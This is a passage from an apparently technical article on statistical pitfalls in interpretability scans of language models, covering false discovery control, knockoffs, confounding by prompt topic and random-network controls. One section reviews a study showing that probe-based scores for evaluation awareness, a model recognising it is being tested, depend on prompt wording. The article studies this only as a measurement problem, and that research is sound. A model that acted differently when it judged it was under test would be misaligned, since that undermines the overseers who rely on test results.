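A researcher who plans to ablate every hit may accept some false ones to miss fewer real ones. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure controls the FDR at a chosen level q. It sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest rank k whose p-value is at or below q × k/m, and counts the components at ranks 1 to k as hits. The table shows this procedure with q = 0.05 for ten components, the last four of which have p-values above 0.1.

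| Rank k | p-value | Bonferroni limit | Benjamini–Hochberg limit | Within the Benjamini–Hochberg limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0004 | 0.005 | 0.005 | yes |
| 2 | 0.004 | 0.005 | 0.010 | yes |
| 3 | 0.016 | 0.005 | 0.015 | no |
| 4 | 0.018 | 0.005 | 0.020 | yes |
| 5 | 0.031 | 0.005 | 0.025 | no |
| 6 | 0.041 | 0.005 | 0.030 | no |

Rank 4 is the highest rank whose p-value is within its limit, so the first four components are hits, including the third, whose p-value is above its own limit. Bonferroni would accept two components, and an uncorrected scan would accept six. The rule is based on the estimated share of hits that are false. With 10 components, a cut-off of 0.018 should let through at most 10 × 0.018 = 0.18 false hits on average. Four components pass it, so the estimated false share is 0.18 / 4, or 4.5%.

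The cut-off loosens as more neurons pass. If 1,000 of the neurons in Gemma-3-4B pass at q = 0.05, the cut-off is about 1.4 × 10⁻⁴, a thousand times looser than Bonferroni's, and about 50 of the hits may be false. If only one neuron has a real link, the cut-off is barely looser than Bonferroni's.

Correlation between tests is more of a problem for FDR control. Burns and colleagues point out that the Benjamini–Hochberg guarantee holds for independent tests and for a large class of positively dependent ones. Neurons can be correlated in either direction, so a scan may fall outside that class. The Benjamini–Yekutieli version holds under any dependence, but for m tests it divides q by 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/m, which is about 13 for 348,160 tests. Even when the FDR is controlled, correlated false hits tend to occur together, so one scan may have none and the next may have 200 because a whole group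 of similar neurons happens to correlate with the labels.

Moghadasi and Ghaderi chose Holm over Benjamini–Hochberg because they planned to read and interpret each hit's description. That choice seems right when a single hit will support a claim. When a list of hits will be tested in further experiments, FDR control is usually better.

### Knockoffs

The methods so far correct marginal tests. Knockoffs can also control the FDR in an L1-penalised joint regression, which has no p-values to correct. *Robust inference with knockoffs* (Barber, Candès and Samworth, 2018) defines a null variable as one that gives no further information about the outcome once all the other variables are known. The procedure is therefore a conditional test, so a latent that predicts hallucination well by itself is null if the other latents already contain all its information about hallucination.

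The researcher first makes a synthetic copy of every latent, without using the labels. The copies must resemble the originals so closely that swapping any latent with its own copy leaves the joint distribution of all the columns unchanged. When the activations follow a normal distribution with mean zero and covariance matrix Σ, a formula does this. For an answer with activations **x**, it draws the copies from a normal distribution with

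mean **x** − DΣ⁻¹**x** and covariance 2D − DΣ⁻¹D

Here D is a diagonal matrix that sets how far each copy may differ from its original. D can't be larger than 2Σ, so copies of strongly correlated latents have to be nearly identical to the originals, and the test has little power to tell a latent from its copy.

Next, the researcher fits one regression to originals and copies together and computes for each latent

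Wⱼ = |weight of latent j| − |weight of its copy|

A copy has no link of its own with the labels. If the original has none either, the two are interchangeable, and Wⱼ is as likely to be negative as positive. A large positive value suggests a real link. The number of values at or below −τ therefore estimates how many null latents are at or above τ. The rule known as knockoff+ takes the smallest τ for which

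(1 + number of latents with W ≤ −τ) / (number of latents with W ≥ τ) ≤ q

and selects every latent with W ≥ τ. Because of the 1 in the numerator, it can never select fewer than 1/q latents. At q = 0.1 it finds at least ten or none at all.

Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, applied this to Pythia-70M, a language model with 70 million parameters. The outcome was whether each of 4,096 film review sentences from the standard SST-2 dataset was positive or negative. This is a property of the text the model reads, not of the model's behaviour. The SAE had 32,768 latents, too many to estimate Σ reliably, so Enkhbayar kept the 512 with the highest average activation. At q = 0.1, the procedure set τ = 0.158 and selected 129 of them.

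With 129 latents at or above the threshold, the fraction stays within 0.1 only if the numerator is at most 12, so at most 11 latents had a W of −0.158 or less. The estimated number of false hits is therefore about a dozen.

Enkhbayar concludes that about 25% of the examined latents carry information about sentiment and that the rest are noise or spurious correlations. The second claim doesn't follow, because a latent can also miss the threshold if its link is weak or if it shares its information with other latents. The published figures suggest that some real links were missed. Of the 512 statistics, 332 were positive and 180 were zero or negative. Null latents should be positive no more often than negative, so they can account for only about 180 of the positive values. That leaves about 150 latents with a real link, give or take 20, compared with the 129 selected, of which a dozen may be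 false.

Five latents had values between −0.445 and −0.297. Negative values are expected from null latents, because a copy that gets more weight than its original does so by chance. The method uses these values to estimate the number of false hits, but Enkhbayar describes such latents as actively misleading.

The guarantee is only approximate in this study. The paper says at one point that it needs no assumption of normality, but the copies came from the formula for normal distributions. SAE activations are never negative and are often exactly zero. The latent with the third-highest W was active on only 5% of the sentences, whereas a normal copy of it would take negative values and almost never be zero, so a swap would be easy to notice. Barber and colleagues proved that the FDR can rise in proportion to the error in the assumed distribution, and they cite heavy-tailed cases in which matching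 only means and covariances fails. Their bounds describe the worst case, so the actual FDR may be close to 10% or well above it.

Even an exact guarantee would not justify Enkhbayar's recommended statement that at most 10% of these 129 discoveries are false, because the FDR is an average over repetitions of the study. A procedure whose list contained no false discoveries nine times out of ten and only false ones the tenth time would also have an FDR of 10%. The list also depends on one random draw of the copies, which *Network knockoffs* (2026) identifies as a general weakness of the method. Derandomised versions repeat the procedure with fresh copies and combine the results.

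A regression classified 77.4% of the sentences correctly, which Enkhbayar takes as confirmation that the latents carry real information. But the regression was fitted to those same sentences, so some of its accuracy may come from fitting noise. Measuring how much would require testing it on new sentences.

### Checking the results as they come in

New prompts are easy to produce, so a researcher whose scan finds nothing may add another thousand and test again. Ordinary p-values don't account for this repeated testing. Testing a single component ten times at evenly spaced points as the data accumulate, each time at the 0.05 level, produces a false hit about 19% of the time.

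The error guarantees of anytime-valid methods remain valid however often the researcher checks the results. Many of these methods use e-values, which *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026), a review of statistical practice, explains as the winnings of someone betting against the null hypothesis. If the hypothesis is true, the game is fair, and a gambler who starts with one unit and can't go into debt has at most a 5% chance of ever holding 20 units. A researcher can therefore reject a single hypothesis at the 0.05 level as soon as its e-value reaches 20.

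The counterpart for estimates is an anytime-valid interval, which remains valid at every sample size. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, proposes such intervals for experiments that patch or ablate components. For an effect measured on a scale from 0 to 1, a simple 95% interval for a sample size fixed in advance extends 0.043 on each side after 1,000 runs, and the simplest anytime-valid one extends 0.095. Anytime-valid intervals that adapt to the variation in the data can be much narrower. In tests on the small GPT-2 with 2,000 runs, they extended about 0.005 on each side, compared with 0.070 for the simplest kind. Anytime-valid intervals still need correction for the number of components, and for a scan of K components Asiaee suggests dividing the permitted error by K, as in Bonferroni.

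Khera's *Anytime-Valid Hypothesis Testing for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Validation* combines e-values with a version of Benjamini–Hochberg that is valid under any dependence between components. It tests the causal effect of ablating each latent, not association, but the error control would work the same way in an association scan. On the task with John and Mary, the method selected six of 89 candidate latents in the small GPT-2 at a level of 0.05. To be among six hits, a latent needs an e-value of at least 89 / (6 × 0.05), or about 297. Five of the six had published interpretations that fit the task.

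Khera also reports that knockoffs with a normal distribution found no latents on the same data. But at q = 0.05, knockoff+ selects either at least 20 latents or none, so if only about six of the 89 matter, it would almost certainly have selected none even with perfect knockoffs.

### Selecting and measuring on the same data

A correction limits the number of false hits, but the measured effects of the hits still tend to be too large, a bias known in genetics as the winner's curse. In the scan with 200 answers per group, a neuron with a true d of 0.4 passes the Bonferroni threshold only when noise raises its measured d above 0.54. Among the scans in which it passes, its measured d averages about 0.58, about 45% above the true value.

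Neuroscientists call the underlying mistake circular analysis, or double dipping. *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* describes it as using the same data to choose what to test and then to draw conclusions about it. Enkhbayar's study, for example, selects latents for their high W statistics, then reports a Cohen's d of 1.79 between the W statistics of selected and rejected latents as a sign of a meaningful separation. The same formula gives a d of about 2.7 when the top quarter of a set of normally distributed random numbers is compared with the rest.

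In cross-validation, a researcher repeatedly fits a regression on most of the data and tests it on the rest, and it is easy to select components using the test data by mistake. Moghadasi and Ghaderi predicted failures from the 100 latents with the largest d and got an AUC of 0.927. They appear to have ranked the latents on all 300 prompts, including those later used for testing, which would inflate the result. A regression on the raw residual stream, with no prior selection, reached 0.929. To avoid the problem, researchers have to repeat the ranking in each round, using only the fitting data.

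For a plain scan, it is enough to find the hits on one half of the data and measure their effects on the other half. The data should be split by question, because two answers to the same question are almost the same data point. Repeating the scan on fresh prompts also tests how reliable the ranking is. Moghadasi and Ghaderi ran their scan on five sets of 300 generated prompts, and four different latents came first. In the original set, the top ten all had a d between 2.66 and 2.93, so which one came first was close to chance. The H-Neurons are not very stable either. When Cavus and colleagues refitted the regression on resampled versions of the same data, pairs of the resulting lists shared, on average, between 45% and 69% of the neurons that appeared in either list.

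Splitting the data doesn't help when the null model is too easy to beat. *Circular and unified analysis in network neuroscience* distinguishes circular analysis of noise, which produces findings that don't replicate, from circular analysis of knowledge, which produces findings that replicate but only repeat what was already known. The second kind occurs when researchers test a new idea against a null model that leaves out known facts, a flaw the article estimates is present in more than 3,000 studies of brain networks. In a scan for hallucination, shuffled labels are a null model of this kind, and the rare-surname neuron described earlier would beat them on any number of new prompts.

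### Many defensible analyses

Before running a scan, a researcher has to choose how to label the answers, which tokens to read, how to pool them and which statistic to use. With three labelling rules, two sets of tokens, four pooling rules and three statistics, there are 72 possible scans of the same data. If the scans were independent and each had a 5% chance of producing a false hit, the chance that at least one of them did would be 97%. Because they share data, the real figure is lower, but it can still be far above 5%.

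Researchers can do this without intending to mislead. *Lessons from a catalogue of 6674 brain recordings* describes researchers who alternate for months between preliminary plots and preliminary tests until they lose track of which came first. In one early study it cites, the researchers openly said they had chosen the time windows after inspecting the signals. Choosing token positions after looking at activation plots is the same practice.

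Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, measured how much such choices matter in circuit discovery, a neighbouring method that looks for the set of connections in a network that carries out a task. The task was again to complete the sentence with the right name, and the network was the small GPT-2. Mahale ran 15,840 combinations of settings, all taken from published software, and summarised each result in a short statement of which layers the task mainly depends on (early, middle or late) and how many connections it uses. Only 7,561 combinations produced a circuit, and 73.2% of pairs of these circuits led to different statements. The most common statement, from 41% of the results, placed the task in the early layers, and the next most common, from 28%, placed it in the late layers.

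Much of this disagreement comes from differences in circuit size, which ranged from 10 to 10,000 connections. When Mahale compared only circuits of equal size and classified their positions only as early, middle or late, 27.1% of pairs still disagreed. Random circuits of the same sizes disagreed 38.2% of the time, so the real ones contain some information, though less than one would hope. Changing the sample of prompts made almost no difference, so a replication with new prompts and the same settings would not have revealed the problem. The study covers one small model and one task, and a scan of single components may be more or less stable.

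The simplest protection is to fix the analysis in advance, as Mahale did for the study itself. Another is to run every defensible version of the analysis and report how many agree on each hit. Permutation can also account for the choice of analysis. For each shuffle, the researcher runs all 72 scans and records the smallest p-value overall, then compares the p-values from the unshuffled data with those minima.

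### Very large samples

With enough prompts, a scan will detect links too weak to matter. A correlation of 0.02 between a neuron's activation and hallucination, measured on 100,000 independent answers, gives

z = 0.02 × √100,000 ≈ 6.3

and a p-value of about 3 × 10⁻¹⁰, far below the Bonferroni threshold for Gemma-3-4B. Yet the neuron explains 0.04% of the variation in the labels. If the two groups are equally large, its AUC is about 0.51, barely above chance.

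At this sample size, any correlation above about 0.017 counts as a hit. Hallucinated and faithful answers differ in topic, length and wording, and many neurons respond at least slightly to each of these, so a large part of the network may pass the test. The null hypothesis of exactly zero correlation is then false for almost every neuron, and the researcher learns little from rejecting it. Burns and colleagues describe an extreme case in tests of a model's inputs. A network's output is a fixed function of its inputs, so changing any one of them will usually alter the output by a tiny amount, and a test for no effect would reject every time. They instead test whether the output is more extreme than it would be if uninformative values replaced the input in question.

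A scan should therefore report an effect size with an interval for each hit. For the neuron above, the 95% interval for the correlation runs from 0.014 to 0.026, which shows how little the neuron predicts. The researcher can also set a minimum in advance, such as a correlation of 0.1, widen the intervals to account for the number of tests, and accept only components whose whole interval lies beyond the minimum. Moghadasi and Ghaderi reported that 105 latents had a d beyond 0.8 in either direction, but they applied that limit to the estimates rather than to their intervals, and chance will have inflated some of the estimates.

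The effective sample size may also be smaller than the number of answers. Suppose the 100,000 answers come from 100 templates with 1,000 variations each, and that the neuron's activation and the label each have a correlation of 0.1 between answers from the same template. The variance of the estimate is then about 11 times as large (1 + 999 × 0.1 × 0.1), so z falls from 6.3 to 1.9. That would not be significant even if the researcher had tested only one neuron.

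## Hits produced by differences between prompts or by any network at all

Hits like the rare-surname neuron replicate on any number of new prompts because they come from a confounder, a third factor that affects both the component and the behaviour. In genetics, the best-known confounder is ancestry.

### Ancestry in genetics, topic in prompts

Many European adults can digest milk because of a variant near the gene for lactase, the enzyme that breaks down milk sugar. The variant is common in north-western Europe and rarer in the south-east, and north-western Europeans are also taller on average. *Discerning the Ancestry of European Americans in Genetic Association Studies* (Price, Butler and colleagues, 2008) discusses a sample of 2,189 people in which the lactase gene was associated with height (p < 10⁻⁶). Adjusting for genetic markers of ancestry corrected this false association. A later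 study of about 19,000 people, *Unappreciated subcontinental admixture in Europeans and European Americans*, confirmed that the variant's links with height and LDL cholesterol were false. Its link with body mass index remained after the same adjustment, so a variant that tracks ancestry can still have a real association with another trait.

Geneticists call this problem population stratification. *STrengthening the REporting of Genetic Association Studies (STREGA)*, a set of reporting guidelines, defines it as the presence of subgroups that differ both in how common a variant is and in their risk of disease. Stratification can produce hits anywhere in the genome. *European Population Substructure* used one variant near the lactase gene as a stand-in for lactose intolerance and tested 749 others against it. At a p-value threshold of 0.001, chance would produce fewer than one hit on average,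 but 17 variants with no physical connection to the gene passed. The strongest had a p-value of 1.1 × 10⁻⁷, lower than those of two variants close to the gene. After an adjustment for ancestry, none of the 17 had a p-value below 0.01.

The STREGA guidelines cite modelling which suggests that the bias from stratification is small in most genetic studies, but they add that even a small bias matters in large studies, which look for small effects. *Genome-Wide Association Studies of Hypertension* also notes that the effect of stratification grows with sample size. The bias is likely to be larger in a scan of a network, because many neurons respond strongly to the topic of a text, whereas most common variants differ only modestly in frequency between European regions.

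Suppose a researcher asks a model 1,000 questions, half of them medical and half general trivia. The model hallucinates on 40% of the medical questions and 10% of the trivia questions. One neuron is active on 80% of the medical questions and 10% of the trivia questions. Within each topic, the model hallucinates equally often whether or not the neuron is active.

| Questions | Hallucinated when the neuron is active | Hallucinated when it is inactive |
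|---|---|---|
| Medical (500) | 160 of 400 (40%) | 40 of 100 (40%) |
| Trivia (500) | 5 of 50 (10%) | 45 of 450 (10%) |
| All (1,000) | 165 of 450 (36.7%) | 85 of 550 (15.5%) |

In the pooled data, the neuron has a z of about 7.7 and a p-value of about 10⁻¹⁴, far below the Bonferroni threshold for Gemma-3-4B. But if the researcher already knows a question's topic, the neuron adds no information about hallucination.

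When a single two-valued confounder is the only source of the association, the false correlation is the product of two others:

r(neuron, hallucination) = r(neuron, topic) × r(topic, hallucination)

In this example, the false correlation is 0.704 × 0.346 = 0.244, and multiplying by √1,000 gives the z of 7.7. Larger samples make the problem worse because z grows with the square root of the number of questions. A neuron that is active on 55% of the medical questions and 45% of the trivia has a correlation of 0.1 with topic, and so a false correlation of about 0.035 with hallucination. Its z would be about 1.1 with 1,000 questions and about 11 with 100,000.

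The simplest remedy is stratification, which compares active and inactive cases within each topic and then combines the results. For each topic, the Cochran–Mantel–Haenszel test counts the hallucinations that occur when the neuron is active and subtracts the number expected if there were no link within that topic. In this example, the differences are 160 − 160 and 5 − 5, so z is zero. A permutation test can make the same correction if the labels are shuffled only within each topic, which gives an average of 165 hallucinations among the 450 active cases, the same as the observed number. Shuffling the labels among all 1,000 questions would give an average of 112.5, so the observed 165 would look very unlikely to be chance.

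Stratification doesn't help if the neuron is active on every medical question and no others, because its activity then doesn't vary within either group. Moghadasi and Ghaderi's scan came close to this, because its strongest latent was active almost exclusively on prompts about keys. The data can't show whether that latent contributes to the failures or only responds to a word that causes them in some other way.

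### Covariates, relatives and the inflation factor

Ancestry varies gradually, so sorting people into a few groups doesn't capture it well. *Principal components analysis corrects for stratification in genome-wide association studies* (2006) introduced what became a standard solution. A principal component is a weighted sum of all the variants. The first component's weights make its values vary as much as possible across people, and each later component does the same for the variation that remains. In Europeans, the leading components roughly follow geography. The researcher adds each person's values on the first few components, often ten, to the covariates X in the regression.

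For prompts, the obvious covariates are topic, template, length and the presence of particular words. Question length is fixed before the model answers, but hallucinating may affect answer length, in which case adjusting for answer length can hide a real link or create a false one.

Adjusting for principal components of the activations would be the closest counterpart to the genetic method, but it could remove real hits along with false ones. This risk is small in genetics because a single variant contributes almost nothing to a component that summarises a whole genome. If thousands of neurons take part in hallucination, however, one of the leading components may represent hallucination itself. Components calculated from word counts, or from a different model's representation of the questions, are safer.

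People in a study may also be related, and relatives resemble one another in both genotype and trait. Geneticists often handle this with a mixed model, which adds a term to the basic regression:

Y = Xᵀβ + Gⱼθⱼ + u + ε

Here u is a random offset for each person, and the model assumes that closer relatives have more similar offsets. In a scan of prompts, paraphrases of a question and repeated answers to it correspond to relatives. The simplest version gives all answers from the same template the same offset. This accounts for the loss of information in the earlier example with 100 templates, where z fell from 6.3 to 1.9.

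A mixed model also removes some of the confounding between templates, but it is hard to predict how much. In genetics, too, Veller and Coop (2024) write in *Interpreting population- and family-based genome-wide association studies in the presence of confounding* that it is often unclear exactly what principal components and mixed models control for, and that both have proved inadequate in important cases. Bouaziz, Ambroise and Guedj (2011) note in *Accounting for Population Stratification in Practice* that how well the available corrections work depends on the type of population structure, the sample size and how unevenly the study sampled each group.

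To check whether confounding remains, geneticists calculate the inflation factor λ. They square the z of every variant, take the median and divide it by 0.455, the median expected if no variant were linked to the trait. A value near 1 suggests little confounding. *Novel Association of HK1 with Glycated Hemoglobin in a Non-Diabetic Population*, a study of 14,618 women, reported a λ of 1.039 before adjusting for ten principal components and 1.033 afterwards. A correction called genomic control divides every squared z by λ.

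The inflation factor is less useful for a network. If the neurons' correlations with topic in the two-topic example were normally distributed around zero with a standard deviation of 0.1, λ would be about 2.2 with 1,000 questions and about 121 with 100,000. A high value doesn't prove confounding, because thousands of neurons with real links to hallucination would also raise λ. Genomic control also applies the same correction to every component, although some are much more confounded than others. With λ at 2.2, it would lower the example neuron's z from 7.7 to about 5.2, which still passes the threshold for the small GPT-2. It would also weaken the results for neurons unrelated to topic. *Challenges and recommendations for conducting epidemiological studies* describes a related limitation in genetics, where genomic control is less sensitive to moderate stratification and subtle subgroups.

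### Siblings and matched prompts

Comparing siblings removes the influence of ancestry without having to measure it, because siblings have the same parents and chance decides which of them inherits an extra copy of a variant. *Within-sibship genome-wide association analyses decrease bias in estimates of direct genetic effects* (Howe, Nivard and colleagues, 2022) used this method on about 178,000 siblings from 19 studies. If one sibling has two copies of a variant and the other has one, the family average is 1.5 and their deviations from it are +0.5 and −0.5. The regression includes the family average as a covariate, so the estimate depends only on the deviations.

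The comparison reduced associations with educational attainment by 47% and with height by 10%, but made little difference for 17 of the 25 traits, including body mass index and blood pressure. Confounding therefore depends heavily on the trait, and a scan that works well for one behaviour may work badly for another. Confounding can also change which variants look important. *Mendelian imputation of parental genotypes improves estimates of direct genetic effects* found that effects measured within families correlated at 0.739 with those from standard studies for educational attainment, but at only 0.490 for cognitive ability.

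Repeated answers to the same question are one counterpart to siblings in genetic studies. If a model gets a question right six times out of ten, the researcher can subtract the average activation across the ten answers from each answer's activation and test whether the differences are associated with hallucination. Topic, difficulty and the rarity of the names are the same in all ten cases, so they can't explain the result. But the activation at the last token of the prompt is also the same in all ten, because the text up to that point is identical. Only activations during the answer differ, and these may reflect the words that happened to be sampled.

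The H-Neurons study could not compare correct and hallucinated answers to the same question, because its ten-answer filter left no question with both. Whatever makes a question hard could therefore also have produced hits. Labelling tokens, as the study did, helps to exclude neurons that respond to a topic throughout a response, but not those that respond to an unusual name in the answer itself.

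If the model answers one paraphrase of a question correctly and hallucinates on another, researchers can compare the two runs before the answer begins. The topic and facts stay the same, though the wording differs. Another option is the edited pair mentioned earlier, in which only the rarity of a name changes.

Such pairs are seldom perfectly matched. Veller and Coop showed that even comparisons within families can be biased, because parents pass on DNA in long stretches. A sibling who inherits one variant tends to inherit others on the same chromosome, and these may affect the trait. The bias is usually small in humans, but a similar bias from editing prompts may not be. For example, replacing a famous name with an obscure one usually changes the number of tokens and may suggest a different country or period.

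### Hits for reasoning that respond to a few words

Researchers have often searched for SAE latents behind reasoning by comparing step-by-step solutions with other text. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, examined what such latents respond to. They sampled 1,000 texts from a collection of worked reasoning and 1,000 from ordinary web text, in passages of 64 tokens. They scored each latent by its maximum activation and took the 100 with the largest Cohen's d. They did this for 22 combinations of model, layer and reasoning collection.

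The two kinds of text differ in much more than reasoning. Worked solutions are full of phrases such as "wait" and "let us", and these phrases alone may activate a latent. To test this, Ma and colleagues found the tokens that most strongly activated each latent and inserted a few into the web text. Between 45% and 90% of the top 100 latents became more active.

That range includes small effects. Ma and colleagues tried several ways of inserting the tokens, classified each latent by its strongest effect, and counted any significant increase with a d of at least 0.2. With a minimum of 0.8, the range in their main experiments is 23% to 66%, so a large share of the top hits still respond strongly to a few words inserted into text that contains no reasoning.

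Ma and colleagues then used Gemini 3 Pro to look for counterexamples for 248 of the remaining latents. For each latent, the model proposed a pattern that the latent might detect and wrote texts with that pattern but no reasoning. It also reworded the reasoning passages that activated the latent most, keeping their logic. A text without reasoning counted as a counterexample if it produced more than half of the latent's maximum activation on the original passages, and a paraphrase counted if it produced less than 5% of that maximum. None of the 248 qualified as a genuine reasoning feature. Many of them responded to planning phrases such as "Let's break down" or formal ones such as "We are given".

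Under the strict definition used, a genuine reasoning feature had to respond reliably to reasoning, not respond to text that only sounds like reasoning, and stay stable under any paraphrase that preserved the logic. Gemini had up to ten rounds to find counterexamples and also made the final classification. Few latents of any kind might pass this test, so the result would be easier to interpret if we knew how often latents with well-established meanings, such as one for French text, pass it. Ma and colleagues accept that information about reasoning may be spread over many latents, or that one latent may respond to both a phrase and the reasoning around it.

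They also offer a mathematical reason why SAEs might favour simple cues. Their model treats an activation as the sum of two parts:

**h** = a**v**₁ + b**g**

The first part is a cue, such as the word "wait", which always lies along the same direction **v**₁. The second is the rest of the reasoning, which varies from passage to passage and is spread evenly over k − 1 other directions. The vector **g** is random, with an average squared length of 1. The SAE has one latent for every direction and sets the latents' strengths to reconstruct **h**, with a penalty of λ per unit of strength (this λ is not the inflation factor).

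The best strengths are easy to work out. Along each direction, the SAE subtracts λ/2 from the size of the true value and sets the result to zero if it would be negative. The cue keeps a strength of a − λ/2. Each of the other values has a typical size of only b/√(k − 1), so when k is large almost all of them fall below λ/2 and disappear. The expected squared size of what remains is at most

b² √(2/π) e^(−u²/2) / u, where u = λ√(k − 1) / (2b)

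With a = b = 1, λ = 0.5 and 100 other directions, the cue keeps a strength of 0.75, which is 56% of its squared size. The rest of the reasoning keeps at most 1.4%.

The result assumes that reasoning has no stable direction. If a network did represent reasoning along one consistent direction, the same calculation would favour keeping it. The theorem therefore explains how an SAE could miss reasoning that is spread out, but it doesn't show that reasoning is spread out in real networks. Ma and colleagues describe the theorem's role as motivational.

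### Scores that depend on the wording of the prompt

When researchers write the prompts on both sides of a comparison, their choice of words can determine the result. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (Noël, 2026) demonstrated this for evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. Researchers measure it by averaging a model's activations over prompts that announce a test and, separately, over prompts that resemble ordinary use. The difference between the two averages is a direction, and a model's score is how well that direction separates new test prompts from ordinary ones. Two earlier studies used such scores to ask whether larger models are more aware of being tested, and they reached opposite conclusions.

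Noël wrote six wordings that announce a test and six that suggest ordinary use, which make 36 pairs, and put the same tasks inside each. In four Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, the correlation between score and model size ranged from −0.988 to +0.939, depending on the pair. It was positive for 21 pairs and negative for 15. With one test wording held fixed, three of the ordinary-use wordings gave correlations of +0.94, −0.02 and −0.82.

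Random noise doesn't explain these correlations, although correlations based on only four models can easily be extreme. When Noël repeated the calculation on separate halves of the test items, each pair of wordings produced nearly the same trend in both halves. Positive and negative correlations also both appeared in two other families of models. The directions also depended on the wording. Two directions from the same pair of wordings but different tasks had a cosine similarity of 0.9995, where 1 means identical, whereas directions from different pairs averaged 0.37.

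Differences between the models accounted for only 0.8% of the variation in scores. Much of the rest arose because different wordings ranked the models differently. Noël measured the reliability of a comparison between models with a formula from psychological testing:

reliability = M / (M + W/k + I/n + R/(kn))

Here M is the variance between models, W is the variance from wordings that affect models differently, I is the variance from test items that affect models differently, and R is the remaining variance. The number of wordings is k, and the number of sets of items is n. The usual design, with one wording, had a reliability of 0.018, where 1 would be perfect. Unlimited test items would raise this to only 0.021, because they don't reduce W, while unlimited wordings would raise it to 0.541. These figures come from four models and vary between families. Noël estimates that a comparison would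 need about nine wordings, assuming that models differ as much as published scores suggest.

The 400 prompts used for scoring are also flawed because the two sides come from different sources, with multiple-choice questions on one side and real users' requests on the other. A classifier that only counted words separated them with an AUC of 0.993. Noël also built directions with no consistent meaning by randomly reversing the difference between the two prompts in each pair before averaging. Their scores were 70% to 116% of those published in one of the earlier studies. The study tests only whether the usual score is good evidence that models represent being evaluated, not whether they do.

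A scan for hallucination is less exposed to differences between prompts if the labels come from the model's own answers. A scan for deception that compares prompts telling a model to lie with prompts telling it to be honest is fully exposed to them. Its hits may be components that respond to the word "lie", so the researcher should write several versions of each instruction and keep only hits that appear across them. For any scan, the researcher can also train a classifier on word counts, which takes little compute and shows how well the text alone predicts the behaviour.

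### Associations in untrained networks

Activations depend on the text, so even a network that has learned nothing can produce hits. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) named the problem after a 2009 neuroscience experiment. Researchers placed a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis that didn't correct for multiple tests found brain regions that appeared to respond to the emotions in the pictures.

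Méloux and colleagues replaced the weights of BERT, an early language model, with random numbers. They ran 300 sentences from IMDb film reviews through it and averaged the activations over each sentence. Several principal components of the activations correlated with whether the review was positive, at a significance threshold of 0.05. Some of these correlations could be chance, as they were in the salmon, but a simple probe also predicted the sentiment of held-out sentences better than guessing.

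Correcting for multiple tests solves the problem in the salmon study but not this one, because the random network's activations do contain information about the reviews. Positive reviews use words such as "wonderful" more often than negative ones, and a neuron with random weights will, by chance, respond slightly more to some of these words than to others. Its association with sentiment is therefore real and will also appear in new reviews, even though the network never learned anything about films.

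The same can happen in a scan for hallucination. An untrained network can't answer questions, but a researcher can run the trained model's questions and answers through a randomised copy and keep the original labels. In the two-topic example, any neuron in that copy that responds more to medical words would be associated with hallucination.

Méloux and colleagues propose using such copies as the null hypothesis. The researcher applies the same analysis to each copy and calculates a p-value as in a permutation test, with random networks in place of shuffled labels. For a scan of many components, the researcher can record the largest statistic in each random network, which avoids matching neurons between networks. With 20 random networks, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048. That is just low enough to test the strongest component at the 0.05 level, but far too high to test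 components separately with a Bonferroni correction.

They tried the method on three probing tasks, each with 20 random networks. For sentiment, every layer of the trained BERT did better than guessing, but none did significantly better than the random networks. For parts of speech, such as noun and verb, only the middle layers significantly beat the random networks. In the third task, a probe on Pythia-160M predicted the locations of places from their names. The random networks for this task kept the trained model's word representations, and the trained model's final layers clearly beat these networks. The test can therefore detect learning when the evidence is strong. The probe's accuracy on sentiment is no evidence that BERT learned anything about sentiment, though it may have.

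SAEs trained on random networks can also look meaningful. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on randomised versions of the same models. A language model described each latent from texts that activated it, then used the description to judge which tokens in other texts would activate the latent. The scores for these judgements overlapped between the trained and randomised versions of the largest model, but differed more in small models. When the researchers fed the trained model random noise in place of each word's representation, the scores fell to about chance.

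Part of the explanation may be that language is already sparse, since any one text uses few of the words and ideas it could. Suppose an input **x** is a sum of a few active features, **x** = D**z**, where **z** is mostly zeros and D contains the features' directions. Multiplying by random weights W gives

W**x** = (WD)**z**

The directions have changed, but the same few features are active, so an SAE may still find them. Heap and colleagues tested small random networks with nonlinear steps and found signs that such networks can make the data even sparser. They leave open which effect matters more in full transformers.

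Latents in randomised and trained models did differ in what they responded to. In randomised models, latents tended to be active on one token or a few, at every depth. In trained models, latents' activity spread over more tokens in later layers, as one would expect if those latents represented more abstract things. A clear description of a hit is therefore weak evidence that the network learned the feature, especially if it describes a single word. For example, a latent for the word "dosage" could exist in a random network and be a hit for hallucination because medical questions are hard.

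### Random labels as a control

Control tasks use the trained network but change the labels. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) introduced them for probes that identify parts of speech. Each word in the vocabulary gets a random label, which stays the same wherever the word appears. "Run" might have label 12 in every sentence, whether it is a noun or a verb. A probe can learn such labels only by recognising each word and memorising its label. Hewitt and Liang define a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

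| Probe on the language model ELMo | Parts of speech (%) | Control task (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Small neural network | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |

The two probes are almost equally accurate on the real task. But the neural network probe can memorise nearly any labelling of the vocabulary, so its 97.3% accuracy is weaker evidence about what ELMo represents. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability, still presents selectivity as a check on probes.

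A joint regression over thousands of components can memorise far more than a test of a single component. If each question has ten answers, a control task for such a scan would assign each question a random label shared by all ten. A regression that can predict these labels on held-out answers to the same questions is recognising the questions. Splitting the data by question, as recommended earlier, prevents this from raising the regression's held-out score.

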